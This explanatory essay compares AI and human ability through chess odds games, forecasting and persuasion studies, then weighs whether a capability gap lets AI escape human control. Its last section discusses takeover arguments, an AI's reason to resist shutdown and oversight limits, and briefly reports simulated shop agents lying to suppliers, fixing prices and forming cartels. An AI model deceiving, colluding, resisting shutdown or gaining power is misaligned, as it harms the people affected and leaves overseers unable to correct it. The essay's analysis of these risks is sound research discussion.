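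A chess player also knows that a game is in progress and who the opponent is, while someone competing in the real world may not. In Project Deal, the Haiku users got worse bargains than the Opus users and did not notice. Extra resources don't help someone who doesn't know they are in a contest, and a skilled opponent may have good reason to keep them from finding out.

However, the side with more resources can often refuse to take part. A supplier can stop answering an agent's emails, and a shop owner can close the agent's account. A chess player who is a queen ahead can't do this, although the queen-against-knight challenge came close. Participants could draw fairly easily, because Leela tended to allow repeated moves when it was far behind, but a draw did not help them win the prize. Someone who only needs to avoid losing can therefore manage with a smaller advantage than someone who needs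 to win. To refuse in time, the side with more resources has to recognise the threat and be able to do without what the agent provides. The same conditions apply to the advantages that people now have over AI systems.

Evaluators could run odds games in business simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena, giving the weaker agent more starting money in each run until both agents made the same profit. The extra money would measure the skill gap in dollars, for those two agents in that market. If no amount made their profits equal, the weaker agent would lack the skill to put the extra money to good use.

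## Comparing systems with humans

An odds game measures an engine's lead over one player. Claims that AI has reached "human level" are much vaguer, because they rarely specify which people or which activity. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* defines a more precise scale, on which a system can have a different level for each activity.

### Levels of relative ability

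| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that people can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker than people, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally skilled people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
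| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Draughts (checkers) programs in 2007 |

The dates are approximate, and the definition of superhuman is strict. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, but it lost one of the six games, so on this scale it was still high-human.

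A system can also reach a higher level without reaching every level below it. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a perfect program is optimal at that game but not superhuman. Even in draughts, an optimal program can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

Arbital advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests that a system has the same balance of abilities as a human. A system that holds a conversation about as well as a person will probably do arithmetic far faster than the person does.

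### Winning every game and still making mistakes

A superhuman engine can beat a person in every game and still make mistakes that the person can see. Older chess engines often misjudged fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can permanently stop the stronger side from making progress. A person could see that the engine's large advantage could not produce a win, yet still lose every game to it. The Go engine KataGo's failure to detect a ring of stones closing around its own is more serious.

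A chess engine is efficient once human advice no longer improves its results. To test this, an evaluator can compare the engine alone with the same engine plus a human adviser. The adviser can help even if he is the weaker player and is wrong most of the time. Suppose that overruling the engine gains 0.3 of a pawn when he is right and loses 0.1 when he is wrong. His advice then helps on average if he is right more than one time in four. As the engine improves, more of the moves that look like mistakes to him turn out to be good. Eventually his advice makes the results worse, even if the engine still makes some mistakes.

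The difference matters when predicting what a system will do. An efficient system will find any route to its goal that a person can see, whereas a system that is only superhuman might miss one.

### When human advice stopped helping in chess

In freestyle chess, players may use as much computer help as they like. People call these human-computer teams centaurs. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's main contribution was usually deciding which program to trust when two disagreed, and much less often their own chess judgment.

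*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) provides the most detailed evidence on how well these teams played. Regan used the engine Stockfish 4 to grade 850 performances from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move. But when Regan ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes, the teams had slightly fewer than half of the top places.

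The size of mistakes is probably the better measure, since a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good. By that measure, the teams were roughly level with the computers. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 to grade moves, which may have favoured the many teams that played with older versions of Rybka. Neither version isolates what the people contributed, because the teams and the lone computers could have had different programs, hardware and opponents.

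When human help stopped being useful is harder to establish. Arbital suggests that pure engines were starting to beat the teams around 2016, but marks the claim as needing a citation. By 2024, Marginal Revolution reported that engines had for years been too strong for it to make sense for a human to choose between them. There was again a question of which engine to trust, because the best ones now work on quite different principles, but another program was making that choice.

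These are informed impressions, so the safest conclusion is that human advice stopped helping at some point between 2008 and 2024. The end of the big freestyle tournaments is weak evidence on its own, since organisers may have lost interest or run out of money while human players were still useful.

### Which humans?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they match or beat. For a test of written English, skilled adults are those who are literate and fluent in English. A competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, an exceptional system reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone.

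Comparing a system only with people trained for the task can change the result. In 2017 CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its test. It was also better than 99% of all people, but only because few people can read a chest X-ray.

Forecasting shows how much a comparison between AI systems and humans depends on which humans are chosen. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives rough scores from summer 2026, some partly guesswork, on a scale based on results from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

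| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without special software | 20 |
| Combined forecast of all Metaculus users | 25 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |

On these figures, the best AI system was far better than an ordinary person, somewhat better than a large crowd and worse than a professional. A company that could hire the best team would have had little reason to replace it with AI, except to save time and money. The choice of human comparison also matters for GDPval, which compares a model with one professional at a time, so matching that professional doesn't mean matching a firm.

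People who use AI are a different kind of comparison group because they can accept the AI's answer. They should therefore do at least as well as the AI alone, unless they reject good answers or take too long to approve them. Once a system is efficient, people can only slow it down or introduce mistakes.

### Strategically superhuman agents

The forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes comparing AI agents with the best groups of humans at real-world strategy. The relevant skills are those of leading executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting how people will behave, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years while adapting to events. An agent that used these skills better than the best groups would be *strategically superhuman*. It wouldn't have to be good at everything, since it could, for example, pay a person to solve a Rubik's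 cube.

The proposal compares agents in their actual situations. A model that is a brilliant strategist would have no strategic power if it were sealed inside a simulation, but with billions of dollars it might outdo any human group. The comparison therefore combines skill and resources, which odds games separate. This suits someone who wants to know which side is likely to get its way, but it is a poor way to compare models, because moving money from one to the other could reverse their ranking.

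In the comments, a reader objects that people will use AI as well. If AI-assisted groups count as human, the bar rises whenever AI improves, and agents might never clear it, however powerful they become. The essay's author accepts a moving bar, since inventions such as crowdfunding have always changed what groups can do. The author agrees that people could in principle stay ahead this way but doesn't count on it, because AI agents could adopt most of the same aids, except for brain implants and genetic enhancement.

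The objection shows that the proposal needs to specify which tools the human groups have. Comparing AI agents with a fixed baseline, such as the best groups of 2025 using that year's tools, would measure AI progress. Updating the baseline to include current groups and tools would show whether agents had overtaken the people they were competing with. An agent could outperform the 2025 groups long before it outperformed current ones.

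### Headroom and luck

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, but arithmetic has a lot, since a computer can do it billions of times faster than a person. A system that matches the best humans could therefore be at the limit of what is possible or far below it, depending on the task.

In most activities, nobody knows what perfect performance would look like, but a system that beats people shows that human performance is not the limit. Go masters used to think they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play. According to Arbital, they raised that estimate to three or four after playing AlphaGo.

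Astral Codex Ten makes a similar estimate for chess. When computers first overtook the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the human to regain the advantage. The human now needs about 2.4 pawns, so top human play must be at least that far from perfect. The distance also depends on thinking time, as Nakamura's blitz defeat at rook odds suggests.

In the children's board game Candy Land, players make no decisions. They draw cards and move as instructed, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else. Most real contests mix skill and luck, and the luck can hide a large difference in skill. Suppose chance decides half of all contests, and one player wins all the rest. She would also win half of those decided by chance, for a total score of 75%, which looks like a gap of only 191 Elo points.

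| Share of contests decided by chance | Highest possible score | Apparent gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |

More skill would not raise her rating above that limit. A player who barely wins each contest that skill decides gets the same rating as one who wins them all easily. But even a modest advantage in each game can make a player very likely to win a long match. A player with a 75% chance of winning each game would win a best-of-21 match more than 99% of the time.

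Luck limits forecasters in the same way. The Brier score, like a solver's loss in SepaRank, is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance of 60%, a perfect forecaster answers 60% and scores 0.24 on average, barely better than 0.25. If the true chance is 90%, the perfect forecaster averages 0.09. How much better AI could become at forecasting therefore depends heavily on how predictable the events in the questions are.

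### A prediction from April 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that few real-world mental tasks will prove to be like chess, where human limitations let AI get far ahead. They argue that in many other areas, people already perform close to the limit set by unavoidable error.

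Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the forecasting prediction.

### Persuasion: AI against debaters and fundraisers

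Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of persuasion so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

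The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The last two columns give effects in points on the 100-point scale.

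| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI was more persuasive than all four comparison groups, though the size of its lead varied by group. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated effects separately for 275 people, and none was clearly more persuasive than the AI average.

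Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, reviewed which of their own conversations had worked, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, although chance could explain the improvement. When people and AI are compared within the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it.

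The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. In the first two experiments, groups that made more claims persuaded more. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well.

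The best humans were as persuasive as the AI when both wrote at the same speed, but less persuasive when both had the same amount of time, and real opponents don't have to slow down. Typing speed seems to be one of the human limitations that Narayanan and Kapoor thought mattered in only a few fields. The experiments didn't test speech, where speed is less of a limitation.

Most of the effect of a single conversation had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI 1.5 points ahead. A campaign that wanted a lasting effect would probably have to talk to people repeatedly.

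People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, so the first three experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In the fourth, which comes closer, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

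AI clearly outperformed trained individuals at getting people to give up a little money. But many donors would say that giving to charity serves their values, and losing up to £1 is a small sacrifice. The prediction also emphasised teams with simple tools, while the canvassers and debaters wrote alone. Since AI's advantage came from its volume of text, several people sharing the research and writing might narrow the gap. The results are strong evidence against the idea that human persuaders are near the limit, at least in text, but they don't quite refute the prediction as worded.

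### Forecasting: from a clear human lead to a close contest

Professional forecasters were well ahead of AI when Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* compiles quarterly comparisons of Metaculus's professionals with forecasting bots. A negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second, and each result is very unlikely to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

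AI systems have recently done much better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people and bots. In spring 2026, humans took first and second place, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it on 5 September. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

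A single Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer, and Preseen's system had fallen from third to 40th. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster has nevertheless changed his mind about AI and now thinks it is close to human performance. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so these contests partly compare AI with humans who are assisted by AI.

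ForecastBench, a continuing test with many more questions, also suggests rough equality. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which becomes less reliable each year.

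Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the test doesn't represent how superforecasters work. In 2024 they forecast mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, but they normally discuss questions in teams, which earlier experiments found made forecasts more accurate. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

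The suspicion about prices applies to people as well as AI, and it makes the tie less informative, because two forecasters who both stay near the market price will get similar scores even if one has better judgment. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters in August and found none that clearly beat the market price it had received. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

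Some AI forecasters have made money by betting against market prices. One Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This example was selected for its success, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that much of the gain came from speed, because an AI can research hundreds of markets a week and bet before others correct the price. As in persuasion, AI could win by doing more work in the same time without making better individual judgments.

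AI may also have weaknesses that these tests don't measure. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But the experts it consulted still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often need answers to such questions to compare the results of different choices.

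Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since a tie is not meaningful outperformance. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should level off at about the level of the best human teams. The professionals' lead disappeared quickly, but that doesn't show whether AI will surpass them, because AI would also catch up quickly if it were about to level off.

### How much room forecasting has left

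In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better at forecasting than the best people. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only a little more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting film revenues and the results of American football and baseball games. Reeves thinks most events people care about are similarly chaotic, so even a much more intelligent forecaster would gain little accuracy.

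Astral Codex Ten replies that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. World events leave more room for forecasting skill. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat someone who always answers 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the corresponding margin for markets in the sports study. Three rough analogies with past improvements, one from chess, put the ceiling for AI between 56 and 85 on the scale where professionals score about 35. If a market stood at 50% on an event that was going to happen, a forecaster at that ceiling would on average estimate a probability between 54% and 62%.

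Reeves's further objection is harder to answer. He expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things but thinks forecasting is an exception. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could win their bet on forecasting without gaining any support for their wider view, just as AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a game of pure chance, would not cast doubt on its abilities. Reeves accepts persuasion as a fairer test, though he doubted in July that AI was already superhuman at it.

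One critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been proved wrong or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have replied to the new results. Their list of main essays, *At a glance*, runs to August 2026 and has no title about either subject. In a July interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan defends the broader claim that AI will take decades to transform society.

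The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer an open contest in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision-makers. Such a contest would come much closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind if the humans could work in teams and use simple tools.

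## What a capability gap implies for human control

An AI system can forecast or persuade better than people without controlling them. *Human control* is people's ability to decide the outcomes that matter to them, and to correct or stop an AI system that is producing different ones. The chess program Stockfish has played far better than any human for years, and anyone can still close it. Some researchers expect people to lose control once AI systems are far enough ahead, but their argument requires premises beyond the capability gap.

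### Four premises

1. The system's goals conflict with people's goals.
2. The system is better than people at the activities that decide the outcome.
3. People's advantages in resources and position do not make up the difference.
4. People cannot withdraw or stop the system in time.

If all four premises are true of some system, people lose control of whatever the conflict is about. The conclusion depends on every premise, so moderate doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. But companies will build many systems, and a single one that meets all four premises would be enough for people to lose control.

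### Gorillas and chess players

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could stay independent alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He calls this "the gorilla problem." The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell attributes this dependence to human intelligence.

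*If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but people have beaten both records inside machines, even though their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. The animals' advantages lasted only until people learned enough to build something better, which suggests that people's present advantages over AI might not last either.

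The comparison with gorillas leaves out some important differences. Gorillas did not build humans, choose what to train them for or have a way to turn them off. Humans also gained power over gorillas slowly. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before they had the farms, guns and large populations that now threaten gorillas' survival. An AI system might need less time, because it could start with what people have already learned and built.

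Russell thinks people could keep control. He thinks the main danger comes from giving machines fixed goals, and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it, since it could learn something about their wishes from the correction. This proposal addresses the premise that goals conflict, but doesn't narrow the capability gap.

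Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose the goals AI systems acquire in training, so a system far more intelligent than people would probably have goals incompatible with human survival. They don't claim to know how it would win, but compare the situation to a chess game against Stockfish, in which an amateur can't predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing.

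The prediction is sound in chess because the rules establish most of the other premises. The players have opposed goals, start with equal pieces, and can leave the game only by resigning or agreeing to a draw. Anyone making the same prediction outside chess needs evidence for each of these conditions.

### Do the goals conflict?

Goals can conflict without hostility, as when two shops want to rent the same building. A conflict over control would arise only if an AI system had a goal so far-reaching that people's decisions got in the way. An agent asked to fix a software bug may gain nothing from influencing next year's events. Much human work is similarly limited, since an engineer or architect usually has to deliver one design, not steer a society. Agents that run organisations for years are more likely to have far-reaching goals. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which proposed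 comparing AI agents with the best human groups at strategy, identifies attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents as the greatest concern.

Simulations already provide evidence of smaller conflicts. In Andon Labs' simulations, shop agents lied to suppliers and fixed prices while pursuing the profit they were instructed to make. This shows that an agent can harm other people's interests while pursuing an assigned goal, but not that these agents had lasting goals of their own.

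Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would trust an AI system with major tasks if it dangerously misunderstood their goals, because it should fail at minor tasks long before then. Many of today's failures are consistent with this view. For example, the office shop's giveaways cost little, and Anthropic changed the agent's set-up before opening more machines.

The usual reply is that good behaviour on minor tasks is weak evidence about a system that can tell minor tasks from major ones. Andon Labs' models often recognised that they were in a simulation, so the concern isn't purely theoretical. But recognising a test is very different from having hidden long-term plans. Of the four premises, the conflict premise has the weakest evidence. Higher capability scores would not strengthen that evidence, because they don't measure how a system tends to behave.

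Arbital also warns designers that if people's safety depends on winning a contest against a system they built, the design is probably already flawed, whoever would win.

### Which activities decide the outcome?

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish beats people at chess even though it still misunderstands some positions that they understand. Similarly, an AI system could win a struggle for control while remaining worse than people in some fields.

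This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it also means many superhuman skills could be irrelevant. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* predicts that agents will threaten humanity's survival only once they are at least as good at strategy as the best human groups.

The evidence on AI's strategic skills is mixed. AI has been more persuasive than expert humans in writing and has forecast almost as well as the best forecasters. But in a simulated business, it still earns far less than Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could. None of these tests measures all the strategic skills together, and an agent that persuades well but wastes its money would not necessarily achieve its goals.

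Fast progress in AI research might not bring strategic skill at the same speed. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that a system rapidly improving itself would have to learn about people mainly from existing records, with few chances to interact with them live. This probably wouldn't keep strategic skill out of reach, according to the essay, but it suggests that a system's scores on research tasks are a poor guide to its skill at handling people.

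People will also have AI, so the relevant gap is between an AI system that makes long-term plans and people who plan with the help of other AI systems. A reader of the same essay therefore expects the first strategic agents to have only a limited advantage.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to the step from capability to control. They think the word "intelligence" hides the difference between capability and *power*, the ability to change one's environment. People can alter the planet's climate today but couldn't ten thousand years ago, although their brains were much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the difference to knowledge, tools and technology. On this view, better AI can add to people's power without having much power itself. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a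 growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

*Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains why the two sides recommend such different policies. One side thinks capability inevitably leads to power, so it concentrates on making powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can intervene between capability and power by deciding what a system may spend, which accounts it may use and which actions need a person's approval.

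This is a good objection to any argument that relies on test scores alone to predict an AI takeover. Even a highly skilled AI strategist running on a laptop has little power if it has no money or outside access and its owner can close the laptop.

People do give agents money and access, however, because capable agents are more useful with them. Andon Labs trusted Luna with a store's budget and staff, although earlier shop agents had lost money. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will remove barriers that would otherwise slow AI's spread. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their reply is reasonable where the business using the AI bears the losses from its mistakes, but less reassuring where someone else bears them or where the mistakes are rare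 and very large.

Nobody knows how large a disadvantage in resources a more skilled AI could overcome. Odds games measure this exactly for chess, but skill may make up for a much larger or smaller disadvantage elsewhere. *Why I'm sceptical of foom* finds mixed evidence in history. Almost nobody has ever gained enormous power, though relatively few people have tried. Some who succeeded, such as the Spanish conquistadors, had surprisingly small strategic advantages. The essay argues that an AI system twelve standard deviations above the average person at both planning and social manipulation could probably gain enormous power without vastly better weapons.

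It is easy to read too much into these examples, because people remember the successful conquerors and most attempts to seize power fail. The conquistadors also had thousands of local allies and benefited from disease, so their success looks less like a victory of cleverness over numbers. However, recruiting allies is the sort of skill that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

Physical limits give people some protection. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that physicists understand energy production well, so even a superintelligent system would probably build something that people had at least considered, such as fusion power. It concludes from this example and from AlphaZero, which decisively beat Stockfish after less than a day of training, that superintelligence is not omnipotence. But physical limits apply to people too, and a system that can persuade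 people to let it use existing power stations doesn't need to invent a new kind.

### Could people match any strategy?

Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI could do whatever an untrustworthy AI does. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) states this more precisely. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning its holder can decide later what to use it for.

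The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the player who moves second had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if he had moved second. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so he would win too. The two players can't both win, so no such strategy exists.

The argument about AI relies on symmetry in a similar way. In a world with resources split equally among 100 groups, an unaligned AI might control one group while people with equally capable, trustworthy AI control the other 99. If all the groups are equally effective at gaining influence, each should end up with about 1% of the total, leaving people with about 99%. A gap between unaided people and AI would then be harmless, because people would have AI to help them compete.

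The argument assumes that people have trustworthy and competitive AI, which is much of what the pessimists doubt. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai suggests treating the assumption as a research goal. Christiano agrees that the research goal deserves a better name, and says he wrote the assumption down for use in other arguments.

Dai also doubts that people could copy a strategy they can't understand. If trustworthy AI defers to its users, it will defer to their mistakes too, which puts it at a disadvantage against an unaligned AI. Christiano replies that users don't need to direct the details. A user could ask for money and for continued control of the company that earns it, and leave the AI to work out how. Dai answers that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe AI involved much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. Broad instructions make the AI more competitive, but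 make it harder for the user to check whether it is still doing what he wants. Dai and Christiano don't settle whether one system can be both competitive enough and easy enough to check.

The symmetry can fail even when both sides have the same options. Suppose people and an AI system are equally strong. Each side gets one chance to take a gamble, and people choose first. The gamble has a 60% chance of putting the side that takes it in charge and a 40% chance of destroying both. If neither side gambles, each has a 50% chance of ending up in charge. The two sides value the outcomes as follows.

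| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People in charge | 3 | 0 |
| AI in charge | 2 | 3 |
| Both destroyed | 0 | 0 |

If people wait, the AI will gamble, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from gambling and only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from holding back. People can then expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Gambling first would give them 1.8, but surrendering gives them 2, so they surrender to an opponent no stronger than they are. They lose because they care more about avoiding destruction. The proof for noughts and crosses doesn't cover this case, because in that game one player's gain is always the other's loss.

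Strategy-stealing can also fail because of timing. People can't match a rival's strategy if they don't know the rival exists, and matching it is useless if the first side to act wins. Christiano also worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reason not to assume that any gap between AI and unaided people is decisive, but it offers little reassurance until people have AI they can trust.

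### How weaker principals direct abler agents

People often control others who are better than they are at the job. A patient can't perform surgery, and most shareholders couldn't run the companies they own. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. Principals don't need to match their agents' skill because they can sue or prosecute a dishonest agent, hire a competitor, or divide authority so that no agent can do much harm alone.

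If this worked equally well for AI, the capability gap would matter much less. The three methods don't carry over equally well, though.

Law works on people partly because they fear fines and prison. An AI system may not care about either, but the company that deploys it does, so the law can still give that company a strong reason to control the system if the rules suit AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act fits agents badly because lawmakers drafted it before agents came into wide use. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. An agent that picks its own tools and works for months can make all three assumptions false.

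Most of the Act's obligations also apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents don't fall into that category. Lawmakers have delayed those obligations until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Responsibility may also be divided unhelpfully, because the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the business that uses it each know things the others don't. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective enforcement needs technical expertise that governments struggle to afford. These criticisms apply to one law, and better rules could address some of them.

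Competition and divided authority depend on agents that won't collude against their principals. A patient can check a surgeon's advice with a second surgeon because the second has no reason to cover for the first. In Andon Labs' simulated shops, some agents readily formed cartels and others refused. An auditor that refuses to collude could be very useful, even if it were less capable than the system it checks. Copies of a single model would be a poor choice for checking each other because they may share weaknesses.

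The size of the gap probably matters too. A surgeon can explain an operation to a patient, who can ask another surgeon whether the explanation makes sense. If no person could follow an AI system's explanation, the principal would have to rely entirely on other AI systems to check it, which has no good precedent in human institutions.

### Stopping a system in time

People can stop an AI system only if they notice the problem, have a working way to stop it, and can tolerate the consequences of stopping it. All three conditions hold for the AI agents that run shops today. For example, Andon Labs can overrule Luna, the agent running one such shop, and closing the shop would disappoint few customers. The premise that people can't stop an AI system is therefore false for these agents.

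AI systems could become harder to switch off as people depend more on them. A company that has let its accountants go can't switch off the agent that does their work without leaving the work undone. Even though the switch still works, a manager may put off using it while the evidence of a problem is unclear.

Russell argues that a capable system might also have its own reason to resist being switched off. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so after being switched off, so almost any fixed goal gives the robot some reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. A system with better strategic skills than people and a goal that conflicts with theirs would therefore also be harder to stop. But this reason has no effect if the system doesn't plan that far ahead or can't affect the switch.

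Speed is another difficulty. Arbital calls a system *strongly superhuman* if it is far better than people at activities with a lot of room to improve on human performance. Such a system would probably carry out its plans faster than people can react, and might win from a much worse starting position. Automatic safeguards can help with speed, as when stock exchanges halt trading after prices fall by a set amount, without waiting for anyone to understand why. These safeguards work only if their designers picked the right signal to trigger them.

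AI systems could also oversee other AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when the overseen system is rated 400 points higher than its overseer, oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the setting.

### Gradual handover

People could also lose control without any contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

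Each step could benefit whoever takes it. A company replaces staff because an agent is cheaper, and a ministry uses AI because it answers letters faster. The process only requires systems that are good enough at one job after another, not one that plans a takeover or is better than people at strategy. The changes can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence the government.

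Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people's rights to own companies and vote in elections would still give them much power once they contributed little else. Countries that live on oil money are a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people if they are in place before governments stop depending on people's contributions.

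Slow change gives people more time to respond to AI, but it can also mean that a response rarely seems urgent. This weakens an argument that some people draw from *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's effects will be manageable because they arrive slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive slowly but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It also rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

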